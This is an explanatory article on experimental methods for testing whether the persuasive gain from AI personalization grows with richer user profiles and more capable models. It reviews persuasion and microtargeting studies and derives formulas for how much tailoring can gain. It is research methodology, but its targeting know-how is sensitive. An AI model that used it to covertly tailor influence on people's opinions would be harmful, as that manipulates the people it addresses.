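# How to test whether AI personalization gains grow with more data and stronger models

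## What it means for a personalization gain to grow

Personalization, in conversational AI, means fitting a system's output to information about the person using it. Salespeople and political canvassers tailored their pitches to individuals long before computers, a practice psychologists call personalized persuasion. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have made this tailoring cheap. Researchers therefore want to know how much more a model influences people's opinions and choices when it has information about them, and whether that extra influence will grow with richer information and stronger models.

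Assistants already collect such information. Users type some of it in as standing instructions. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT added saved notes in 2024, use of past chats in 2025 and an automatically updated summary of the user in 2026. Assistants can also use connected accounts. Google's *Personal Intelligence*, for example, lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube.

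An experiment can test whether personalization makes an assistant more persuasive. Testing whether it makes the assistant *increasingly* persuasive is harder, and requires defining that growth before collecting data.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The largest experiments so far are a good guide to the method. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom across three studies. Each participant first rated a political position on a three-item scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box. A computer then randomly assigned participants to a treatment or control group. Those in the treatment group had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a set position, while those in the control group had no persuasive conversation. All participants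 then rated the position again.

The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average final rating in the control group. If the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group at 54, the effect is 8 percentage points.

Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the conversation, so the effect on an individual can't be observed. The average effect can be estimated. As Bulbulia (2024) explains in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, random assignment leaves the groups alike except by chance, so the difference in their averages estimates the effect of the treatment. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of anything else that changed the ratings, such as the day's news or answering twice.

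Studies use "points" to mean different things. On a 0–100 scale, an average shift of 8 points may mean that everybody shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot. Other studies count the share of people who pick one side of a yes-or-no question, which gives very different numbers. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread), equivalent to 21 percentage points on a two-option policy item. Those 21 points can't be compared directly with 8 points on a 0–100 scale.

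### The gain, and three ways it can grow

Write E(d, c) for the persuasive effect of model c when it has profile d, where a profile is whatever information about the person the researchers supply. Write E(0, c) for the effect of the same model with no profile, which is the generic arm of the experiment. The personalization gain is the difference:

G(d, c) = E(d, c) − E(0, c)

Both effects are measured against the same control group, so the control group cancels out of their difference. A researcher can therefore estimate G by comparing personalized with generic conversations directly, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

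The size of the gain depends on the baseline. A generic model starts with no information about the person but can learn some during the conversation, since people reveal a good deal about themselves while arguing. G therefore measures the value of having the information *beforehand*, which will be smaller than the value of tailoring as a whole. Some experiments also include a mismatched profile, which contains another person's details. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a pair of studies on charity appeals, found that falsely personalized messages did worse than generic ones. Subtracting the mismatched result instead of the generic one would have inflated the gain by including the damage done by wrong information.

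Let d₁ be a sparse profile, such as age and political party, and d₂ a detailed one, such as a year of chats. Let c₁ be an older model and c₂ a newer one. "The gain grows" can then mean any of the following.

- **Growth with data, at a fixed model:** G(d₂, c) − G(d₁, c). The model stays the same and the profile gets richer.
- **Growth with capability, at a fixed profile:** G(d, c₂) − G(d, c₁). The profile stays the same and the model gets stronger.
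- **Extra growth when both rise:** [G(d₂, c₂) − G(d₁, c₂)] − [G(d₂, c₁) − G(d₁, c₁)]. This is the amount by which the stronger model gets more out of the additional data than the weaker model did.

Suppose that moving from the thin profile to the rich one adds 0.3 points with the older model and 0.5 with the newer. Statisticians call the extra 0.2 points an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Anyone who forecasts that rich data and strong models will compound each other is forecasting a positive interaction. The interaction can be zero even when the gain grows with data and with capability separately.

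The three quantities require different numbers of experimental groups. Measuring growth with data takes only two, because both groups use the same model and its generic effect cancels, leaving E(d₂, c) − E(d₁, c). Measuring growth with capability takes four, a personalized and a generic group for each model, because each model has its own generic effect that must be subtracted. Measuring the extra growth also takes four, with two profiles crossed with two models. An experiment with only one profile and a generic arm can show growth with capability, but not whether a stronger model makes better use of more data.

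### Points or proportions

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added an average of 0.43 points to a generic effect of 8.5. The figures below are invented, but the gains are of a realistic size.

| | Generic effect | Personalized effect | Gain in points | Gain as share of generic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8.0 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Newer model | 12.0 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 5% |

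The gain rose by half in points, from 0.4 to 0.6, but it did not change as a proportion of the model's score without a profile.

Both answers are correct. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which covers trials that test two treatments at once, gives the standard formula for each scale. On the additive scale, the interaction is the result with both treatments, minus each result with one treatment alone, plus the result with neither. Here that gives 12.6 − 12.0 − 8.4 + 8.0 = 0.2 points. On the multiplicative scale, it is the ratio (12.6 × 8.0) / (12.0 × 8.4) = 1, which means there is no interaction.

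The disagreement comes from two definitions of "no growth". On the additive scale, the gain has not grown if a profile still adds 0.4 points, which would bring the newer model to 12.4. On the proportional scale, the gain has not grown if a profile still adds 5%, which would bring the newer model to 12.6. No result can meet both definitions. More generally, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. So when profiles have some effect and newer models are more persuasive, a researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can nearly always find a change in the gain to report.

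A gain can grow in points while shrinking as a percentage. If the newer model had reached 12.5 with a profile, the gain would have risen from 0.4 to 0.5 points but fallen from 5% to about 4% of the generic effect. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan (2021) give a similar example, using simulated data on a company that offers mentoring to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The reduction is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote workers relative to their original rate (76% against 30%). Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale based on the decision at stake.

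For persuasion, points are usually the better primary measure because the main concern is how far a population's opinions will shift. A gain that rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points is a larger shift regardless of how the generic model performs. The proportion is useful for a narrower question, whether personal data is becoming more important to AI persuasion or the gain is growing only because AI arguments are improving in general. The proportion is also harder to estimate, because it brings the control group back into the calculation and divides one uncertain number by another. From here on, "growth" means growth in points unless stated otherwise. A study should commit to one scale in its preregistration, the public plan that researchers file before collecting data, and can report the other beside it.

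A rating scale with an upper limit can also distort the measured gain. Someone who starts at 97 out of 100 can move up only 3 points, however well a model uses their profile. If a newer model pushes many people close to 100 without any profile, personalization has little room to add more, and the measured gain may shrink even if the model uses the data just as well. Rohrer and Arslan show that such ceilings produce spurious interactions, and that the problem gets worse the more strongly the moderating factor itself affects the outcome. In the table, that factor is the model, which moves opinion ten times as much as the profile does. It helps to choose issues on which people start near the middle of the scale, and to use statistical models that treat a rating of 100 as "100 or more".

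### Why two true findings do not add up to growth

There is good evidence for the first finding, that newer models persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 8.62 points for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.76 for the March 2025 version. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, then found that AI systems beat professional canvassers and championship debaters, and traced the advantage to how quickly the systems supply large amounts of information. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees a clear trajectory in the research, from models that match ordinary people to models that beat the best human persuaders, but doubts that the effect carries over outside experiments. All of this concerns E, the total effect. If a model gets better at presenting facts to everyone, its generic and personalized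 effects rise together, and G can stay the same.

The other finding is that personalization works, meaning that G is above zero for some profile, model and task. Even that varies with the setting. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. A positive gain at one level of data also doesn't show whether the gain grows with more data. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, reviews experiments that used fairly thin profiles and concludes that with much richer ones the influence "would likely increase further". It might, but it might equally level off after the first few facts, if a person's age and politics already provide most of what a persuader can use. The review also includes a result that personalized AI messages were up to six times as persuasive as messages written by humans, but this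 is not a personalization gain, since the comparison changes the writer as well as the profile.

A newer model can persuade more than an older one, and personalization can work with both, without the gain from personalization growing. If the older model's generic effect is 8.0 and its personalized effect is 8.4, its gain is 0.4 points. If the newer model's generic effect is 12.0, a personalized effect of 12.1, 12.4 or 12.6 means that the gain falls to 0.1, stays at 0.4 or rises to 0.6. The gain could plausibly fall because a stronger model may work out from a few replies what a weaker one could get only from a profile. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) quotes the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny, who expects highly personalized persuasion to become a reality if AI keeps improving at its present pace. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't settle whether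 the gain will rise or fall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization, and it lists how tailoring interacts with model capabilities as an unanswered question.

Comparing past studies by date can't replace an experiment, because the studies differ in more than the model they used. Some target people by demographics and others by personality or moral values, as Kellogg Insight notes. If a 2026 study finds a larger gain than a 2024 study, the cause could be the newer model, but it could also be a difference in the profile, the topic or the participants.

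### What a study has to get right

The definition is short but awkward to apply. The first step is to check whether personalization can help at all. If everyone responds best to the same message, using profiles to choose messages can't improve on it. The possible gain is therefore limited by how much the best message varies from person to person, whatever model is used.

The experiment then has to change d alone, which is hard because a richer profile also makes the prompt longer and adds more places for stale or wrong details. Changing c alone is harder still, because successive releases differ in their post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation) as well as in general capability. Both factors have to vary within one experiment, on the same issues and with participants from the same pool. Otherwise, any difference between the occasions could affect the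 comparison between models. The experiment also needs many participants, because the growth in the table is only 0.2 points, half the older model's gain, and an estimate of it combines the sampling errors of four group averages.

The definition is harder to apply to assistants with memory, because the assistant builds the profile from conversations over several weeks instead of receiving it from the researcher. A model that asks better questions will end up with a richer profile, so d depends on c, and a study can't separate growth with data from growth with capability unless it is designed to do so. The date of measurement also matters, since a gain that exists five minutes after a conversation may have vanished a month later. The richest profiles consist of private material on companies' servers, so consent and access determine which values of d a researcher can test.

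## How much there is to gain from knowing the person

Tailoring can raise a model's average persuasive effect only if different people respond best to different messages. Researchers call differences in how the same message affects different people heterogeneous effects, but not all of these differences are useful for tailoring.

Suppose a campaign has two arguments for a carbon tax, one about health and one about jobs. The health argument moves Ann 6 points and Ben 3, while the jobs argument moves Ann 4 points and Ben 1. Ann is easier to persuade, but health is the better argument for both, so a profile that distinguishes them would help the campaign decide whom to contact but not what to say. If Ben's numbers were reversed, so that health moved him 1 point and jobs 3, using either argument on both people would average 3.5 points. Matching each person to the right argument would average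 4.5, so tailoring could add at most 1 point.

### The ceiling with two messages

The same reasoning gives a formula for a whole population. Let D be message A's effect on a person minus message B's effect on that person. Assume that the messages are equally good on average, so D averages zero, and that D follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s.

A persuader who knew everyone's D would give A to the people with a positive D and B to the rest. Each person would then get the average of their two effects plus half the gap between them. Ann's two effects average 5, and half her gap of 2 brings her to 6. For a normal distribution centered on zero, the average size of the gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. Half of that is the gain over using either message on everyone:

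ceiling = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.40s

Nobody can observe D directly, so a profile can offer only a prediction of it: the average D among people with that profile. Write R² for the share of the variation in D that these predictions account for. The predictions then have a standard deviation of s√R², which takes the place of s in the formula:

gain ≈ 0.40s√R²

If s is 5 points, a figure chosen for illustration, the ceiling is 2.0 points. A profile with an R² of 5% gains about 0.45 points, and one with an R² of 20% gains about 0.89. The first 5% of the variation therefore adds as much as the next 15%, so early facts about a person can matter far more than later ones, even if the later ones are accurate.

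The 0.40 multiplier assumes a normal distribution. If the only useful fact is a trait that splits the population in half, such as which of two parties someone supports, the predictions take two values and the multiplier is 0.50. The multiplier is smaller when the difference is concentrated in a few people. Suppose the two messages work equally well for 96% of the population, while 2% respond 25 points better to the first message and 2% respond 25 points better to the second. The standard deviation of D is still 5 points, but perfect assignment gains 0.5 points instead of the 2.0 it would gain under a normal distribution.

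### Unequal averages and longer menus

Real messages usually differ in how well they work on average. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 ads that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average ad moved vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election, and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was roughly half the average effect.

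When one message has a lead, a profile helps only where it overturns that lead. If message A is better by L points on average, and w stands for s√R², the gain over giving everyone A is wφ(L/w) − LΦ(−L/w), where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With s still at 5 points:

| Share of variation predicted (R²) | Gain if averages are equal | Gain if one message leads by 2 points |
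|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.15 |

In the right-hand column, a weak profile is almost useless because it recommends the trailing message for only about 4% of people. Raising R² from 5% to 20% increases that share to about 19% and multiplies the gain by about fourteen. The rule that more data brings diminishing returns therefore holds when the messages are evenly matched, but can fail badly when one is the clear favorite.

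Perfect assignment can gain more when there are more messages to choose from. Suppose that all the messages are equally good on average, that people's responses to each vary independently, and that the difference between any two messages' effects has a standard deviation across people of s = 5 points. Perfect assignment then gains 2.0 points with two messages, 4.1 with five, 5.4 with ten and 6.6 with twenty. Even predictions with an R² of 5% gain 1.2 points with ten messages, which is more than predictions with an R² of 20% gain with two. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because ten rewordings of one argument are closer to one message than to ten.

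Having more messages to choose from also improves the generic alternative. In the 2020 elections below the presidential level, Hewitt and colleagues estimated an average ad effect of 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. If those effects follow a normal distribution, the best of ten such ads would have an effect of about 2.0 points, and a campaign could show it to every voter without knowing anything about them. Finding that ad takes a pretest, and a small pretest will sometimes pick the wrong one. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* simulates this problem for menus of 2 to 20 messages and pretests of 500 to 20,000 people. A study of personalization therefore needs a strong message in its generic arm. If that message is mediocre, the benefit of better writing would look like a benefit of knowing the person.

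### Where data and capability enter the formula

Richer data can raise R². In the 2012 American election, for example, campaigns bought estimates of individual voters' policy positions. *Accuracy of Microtargeted Policy Positions* found that these estimates were 36% to 82% accurate, depending on the issue and state. They were most accurate in Florida, which records party and asks for race when people register to vote. But R² in the formula concerns which message would move a voter, and someone's opinion on immigration may reveal little about that.

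A stronger model could raise the gain by making better predictions from the same profile, which again raises R². It could also write a wider range of arguments that are good enough to use, which raises s or lengthens the menu. Older campaigns had to choose from the ads they had filmed, but a language model can write a new argument for each person.

The two routes differ in whether a stronger model makes extra data more valuable. Suppose a richer profile raises R² from 5% to 20%, and a newer model doubles s from 5 to 10 points. The richer profile then adds 0.45 points with the older model and 0.89 with the newer one, a positive interaction between data and capability. Now suppose s stays at 5, but the newer model is better at inference and reaches an R² of 20% from the thin profile and 25% from the rich one. The richer profile still adds 0.45 points with the older model but only about 0.11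 with the newer one, because the stronger model replaces some of the data.

The gain shrinks when the generic arm picks up clues during the conversation. If the model can reach an R² of 10% from the conversation alone and 20% with a profile, the formula gives a gain of about 0.26 points from the profile instead of 0.89.

We can't tell from a measured gain alone which factor limits it. The average gain of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found would fit the two-message formula equally well with s = 5 and an R² of about 5%, or with s = 2 and an R² of about 29%. Better data could eventually raise the gain to 2.0 points in the first case, but to no more than 0.8 in the second. Forecasts based on the same experiment could therefore differ widely, which is a reason to measure both the average gain and how well profiles predict responses.

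### Testing a targeting rule on new people

A targeting rule chooses a message for a person based on their traits. Researchers can learn one by showing people randomly chosen messages and looking for the kinds of people who responded best to each. Scoring the rule on the same people used to learn it will exaggerate its value.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 2,000 people each see one of two equally effective ads. An analyst sorts them into 20 demographic groups of 100, half of whom saw each ad, and picks the ad with the higher average rating in each group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the ads within a group will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5. The 0.40s formula applies to this noise just as it does to real differences, so the chosen ads will appear to beat the average by 2.0 points. Choosing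 ads this way for new people would gain nothing. Using more traits would make the groups smaller and the false gain larger.

The remedy is to learn the rule on one part of the sample and test it on another. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, did this during the 2020 presidential campaign with five ads attacking Joe Biden. The first stage showed each person a random ad and used their responses to train a statistical model. In the second stage, new respondents answered the same questions and saw the ad that the finished model picked based on their answers. Respondents couldn't tell which stage they were in. Jacobs-Harukawa reports that targeting raised the share with an anti-Biden view by 8.7 percentage points among people who had no party alignment and had not yet voted.

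Because the comparison was with a random ad, that figure combines the benefit of matching ads to people with the benefit of avoiding weak ads. Avoiding weak ads needs no personal data, so the figure is not a personalization gain in the sense used here. The design also assumes that nothing else changed between the two stages, which is questionable in the middle of an election campaign.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made the stricter comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Microtargeting means using personal data to decide which political message each individual sees. As MIT News' *Study* describes the work, the researchers first showed video ads at random to more than 23,000 people. The ads concerned an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, or universal basic income, and a control group got only basic information about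 the policy. A second phase assigned more than 5,000 people to one of four conditions:

- the basic information alone
- an ad picked at random
- the ad that had done best overall in the first phase
- an ad that a machine-learning model, trained on the first phase, picked for that person

The researchers also varied how many personal characteristics the model could use, from one to four. Candidates included party, ideology, age and moral values.

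Targeting ads on one characteristic was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. Adding more characteristics brought no further benefit. The advantage depended heavily on the issue. Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro-targeting* reports that targeted ads about immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one. In a second experiment, where the campaign could also choose which issue to raise with each person, targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested ad, though it clearly beat untested ads.

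Seventy percent is a share of the best ad's effect, so the gain in points may still be small. If the best ad moved people by 2 points, targeting would add 1.4. The finding about extra characteristics is more relevant to whether gains grow with data, but it could have several explanations. Knowing someone's party may already reveal most of what their ideology and moral values would. A rule with more inputs also has more chances to fit noise, even with 23,000 people, because they were spread across many ads. And the square root in the formula makes modest improvements in prediction hard to see. The experiment is good evidence that targeting on four survey answers works little better than targeting on one when the set of ads is fixed. It is much weaker evidence about a year of private chats, or about a model that can write its own messages.

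Outside politics, by contrast, *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* found a larger gain from targeting when its model used more variables. It used statistical models to match people with messages about energy-efficient light bulbs and measured average energy intensity, where lower is better. Targeting beat the best uniform message by 0.01 with the ten most influential variables (1.86 versus 1.87) and by 0.04 with twenty (1.84 versus 1.88). The uniform benchmark also differed by 0.01 between the two models, so the exact ratio of the gains means little. Still, more variables can help on some tasks, so we can't assume that one trait is generally enough.

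### Predicting persuasion from years of posts

The information an assistant with memory holds is more like a person's past writing than like survey answers. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether past writing helps predict which arguments will change a person's mind. The data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. A language model had to predict whether the poster had awarded each comment a delta. It could draw on the poster's earlier Reddit activity, which averaged 784 posts and comments for each opinion.

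The system first writes a search query for something the post doesn't reveal, such as how much its writer values individual autonomy. It retrieves a handful of matching old posts, summarizes them in a short profile and passes that to the model making the prediction. Park and colleagues trained the query writer and the summarizer to produce queries and profiles that led to correct predictions. They kept all of a poster's opinions in either the training set or the test set, so the scores reflect predictions about people who were not in the training data.

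With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the F1 score rose from 0.33 without history to 0.47 with it. F1 combines the share of predicted deltas that were real with the share of real deltas that the model predicted. It depends on how readily a model predicts a delta, so it can rise even if the model gets no better at telling successful comments from unsuccessful ones. AUC avoids this problem by measuring how often the model rates a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. AUC rose only from 0.654 to 0.683.

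The choice of measure also changes which model benefited most:

| Predicting model | Change in F1 from adding history | Change in AUC from adding history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.03 | −0.01 |

The larger Llama model gained much more from the history than the smaller one when measured by F1, but the smaller one gained more by AUC. All three models are far behind those of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence about current systems, but it does show that a claim about capability and data can easily depend on the choice of metric.

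More text about a person did not always improve predictions. Predictions were often worse with a summary of the person's entire history than with no history, and profiles limited to demographic traits did worse than the trained profiles with every model. Which information was useful also depended on the model. When Park and colleagues ranked each person's old posts by how much they helped a given model, any two models shared only about 1.25 of their top five. Giving two models the same rich profile may therefore favor one of them.

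These scores can't be used as R² in the formula. Predicting whether a comment will succeed partly involves recognizing good comments and open-minded people, like Ann, who was easier to persuade with either argument. The formula needs a prediction of which argument will work better on a given person. Reddit users also chose which posts to answer and what to write, so the comments weren't randomly assigned. The study shows that past writing contains some information about persuasion, but not how much a persuader would gain by using it.

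### Whether people mostly respond alike

Some political scientists think that s is small. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 ads with the same design throughout. The average ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. They found little sign that these small averages conceal large effects that cancel out, as a common theory held, with some people moving toward the candidate and others away. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside battleground states. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock makes the more general claim that everyone who receives persuasive information updates in the same direction and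 by about the same amount.

Theories about which groups will respond to which appeals have also done poorly. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) found that messages tailored to the moral values of different groups had mixed results across issues, while some messages were many times more effective than others for the same goal. On that evidence, a campaign should spend its money finding the best message for everyone. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal?* (2025) makes a similar case for climate campaigns, where broad appeals can shift opinion without individual targeting.

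The main reply is that failing to find variation does not show that there is none. Detecting differences between groups takes far more people than detecting an average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues that researchers who leave out an interaction because they can't estimate it well are in effect assuming that it is zero (*To Change the World, Behavioral Intervention Research Will Need to Get Serious*, a blog post about an essay by Tipton, Bryan and Yeager). Coppock and colleagues also compared people by party and state, so their results limit how much those traits can matter, but not how much people vary within a party. Parallel movement is also compatible with some tailoring. Ann and the second version of Ben both move toward the carbon tax whichever argument they hear, but they still need different arguments.

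The experiments that tested targeting on new people are stronger evidence that people don't all respond alike. If they did, targeting by a single trait could not have beaten the best ad in the Tappin study. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that political ads matched to personality kept an edge over unmatched ones even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. Coppock's claim that people respond by "about the same amount" seems roughly right for a typical campaign ad, but it leaves room for differences that a well-tested targeting rule can exploit on some issues.

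It is less clear what the evidence from ads implies for conversations with AI. So far, personal details have not reliably made language models more persuasive. Neither *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* nor *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that customized messages clearly beat a single generic one. But AI conversations have much larger effects than ads, which leaves more room for the effect to vary from person to person. Suppose that s is half the average effect in both settings. For an ad that moves people 0.7 points, the most that tailoring could add is then about 0.14 points, which is too small for most studies to detect. For a conversation that moves them 8.5 points, it is about 1.7 points.

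## Varying what the model knows about each person

To measure how the gain changes with data, researchers give the same model more information about some participants than about others. They have to assign these amounts at random and keep everything else the same across groups. Keeping everything else the same is harder, because collecting personal details, adding them to a prompt and telling a model to use them can each affect persuasion.

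### Collect everything first, then randomize

Every participant fills in the whole profile, and only then does a computer decide how much of it the model sees. The levels are nested, meaning that each one keeps the earlier information and adds a layer:

1. nothing
2. the person's starting opinion on the issue
3. demographics, such as age, education and party
4. scores on values and personality questionnaires
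5. free text, such as a few paragraphs on what matters to the person
6. summaries of the person's past chats with an assistant

The difference between neighboring levels estimates how much a new layer of information helps a model that already has the earlier layers, so it depends on the order in which the layers are added. If personality scores overlap with demographics, they may add nothing after demographics but still be useful alone. Testing whether chat summaries could replace a questionnaire requires an extra group whose model sees only the summaries. People without chat history have to be left out of every group, because otherwise only the top level would consist entirely of regular AI users.

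Asking only the personalized groups for their details would save time but bias the comparison, because a long questionnaire makes some people quit. Suppose that 20% of participants are impatient and would change their opinion by 4 points after a conversation, while the other 80% would change theirs by 9, for an average of 8.0. If only the personalized group gets the questionnaire and half of its impatient people quit, the average change among the rest is 8.4. The profile then appears to add 0.4 points even if it has no effect on the model's replies. This false gain is about as large as the average gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

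Answering the questions can also affect people directly. Someone who has just rated their own religiosity may read a charity appeal differently, whoever wrote it. For the same reason, all groups should get the same explanation of how the study may use their answers.

The participant's starting opinion is a separate level of information because some "generic" models have it and others don't. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting position, so even its generic message depended on which side the person was on. The gain from personalization over that message isn't comparable with the gain over a generic model that argues for a randomly chosen side.

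*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varied what a DeepSeek model knew about 813 people in China as it chatted with them about genetically modified food. Everyone first answered the same questions. The model then received no personal information, only their demographics, only their view of the food's risks, or both. The table shows, on a seven-point scale, how much more attitudes improved in each personalized group than in the group whose model received no personal information.

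| What the model saw | Gain over generic | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.060 | 0.088 |
| View of the risks | 0.107 | 0.088 |
| Both | 0.193 | 0.090 |

The results don't support Xi and colleagues' conclusion that tailoring helps only when it combines the two kinds of information, even though only the combined gain is statistically significant (p = 0.031). That gain was just 0.026 more than the sum of the two separate gains, 0.167. The group with both kinds of information led the groups with one by 0.133 and 0.086, which is at most about one and a half standard errors, so it isn't clearly ahead of either. The estimates rise with richer data, which is consistent with a growing gain but also with a constant gain of about 0.12 at all three levels. The combined gain would also not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons against the same generic group,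 which requires a p-value below 0.017.

The 0.193 equals about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. If it is real, it is several times the 0.43 points in the much bigger British experiments. Information about someone's view of the specific issue may improve personalization more than demographics do, but this study is too small to establish that.

### What to compare a personalized model with

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an often quoted figure that shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In the study, 900 people debated for ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned which side each participant argued and whether the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation,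 which everyone had given in a survey beforehand. Each of the four combinations of opponent type and access to this information had 150 debates. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Each of the three rows shows the change in the odds that a participant ends up agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a human opponent without a profile. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

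| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The commonly quoted 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 a profile. The personalization gain is the ratio between the last two rows, 1.812 / 1.219, which is about 1.49, or a rise of roughly 49%.

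That gain is uncertain. The original article reported it as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced this to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a rise of 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07), so the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a very large one. The article now says that the comparison can't establish an advantage from personalization.

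The original article also converts the 81.2% to a 64.4% chance that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, excluding ties. The same conversion gives personalized GPT-4 about a 60% chance of being more persuasive than generic GPT-4, with an interval from 49% to 69%, where 50% means no difference.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) relied on the wrong comparison when they planned their sample for *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They treated the 81.2% as the effect of personalization, which their formula converts to a standardized effect of 0.33. The same formula converts 48.7% to 0.22, an effect that takes more than twice as many participants to detect. Every model in their experiment had a profile, so they couldn't measure the gain from personalization themselves.

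Even the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 changes more than the data. Only the personalized prompt told the model to "astutely use this information" to be more convincing. Some of the difference could come from that push to persuade, which would have been possible without any profile. Additional comparison groups can separate these causes:

| Comparison group | What the model receives | What the full-profile group's lead over it measures |
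|---|---|---|
| Generic | No profile and no instruction to tailor | The whole personalization gain |
| Instruction only | The instruction to tailor, but no data | The value of the data, without the effect of the instruction |
| Irrelevant profile | The instruction and equally long text with no bearing on the issue | The value of relevant details, without the effect of a longer prompt |
| Mismatched profile | The instruction and another participant's profile | The gain from correct details plus the damage from wrong ones |

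The generic arm remains the main comparison, and the other arms help explain the gain. A study can use fewer participants by running those other arms only at the richest level, where the prompt is longest and contains the most details that could be wrong. Shuffling the real profiles among participants is a simple way to create mismatched profiles, because the shuffled set has the same lengths and format.

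Comparing accurate personalization with mismatched personalization can overstate the gain, and the amount can vary even between the two donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. The experiments had 658 and 642 participants, who each read six charity posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Some posts were generic, some fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity (accurate), and some fitted roughly the opposite kind of person (false). Accurate posts raised more than false ones in both experiments, but only the comparison with generic posts shows that the reasons differed. In the first experiment, accurate posts did no better than generic ones, so the lead came from false posts raising less than generic ones. In the second, accurate posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and false posts 11.0%, so nearly all of the lead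 was a gain over generic posts.

The false posts were also an extreme test. A post written for an older, religious, right-leaning man might go to a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. A randomly chosen stranger's profile would match the reader on some of these traits, so it should do less damage.

The second experiment is weaker evidence about AI than its 13.7% figure suggests, because that figure averages posts by humans and by GPT-4.5, and the GPT-4.5 posts were reused from the first experiment. Only the human posts changed, with new writers competing for a cash prize by writing appeals for people like themselves. Readers of the GPT-4.5 posts rated generic and personalized versions as equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, and false ones at 4.55. The six posts also competed for one bonus, so a gain for one could partly be a loss for another.

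*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* leaves a similar ambiguity. In one of its studies, people who were one standard deviation more liberal gave about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician whose messages appealed to liberals instead of conservatives. They may have liked the matching message or disliked the other one.

### When tailoring gets in the way

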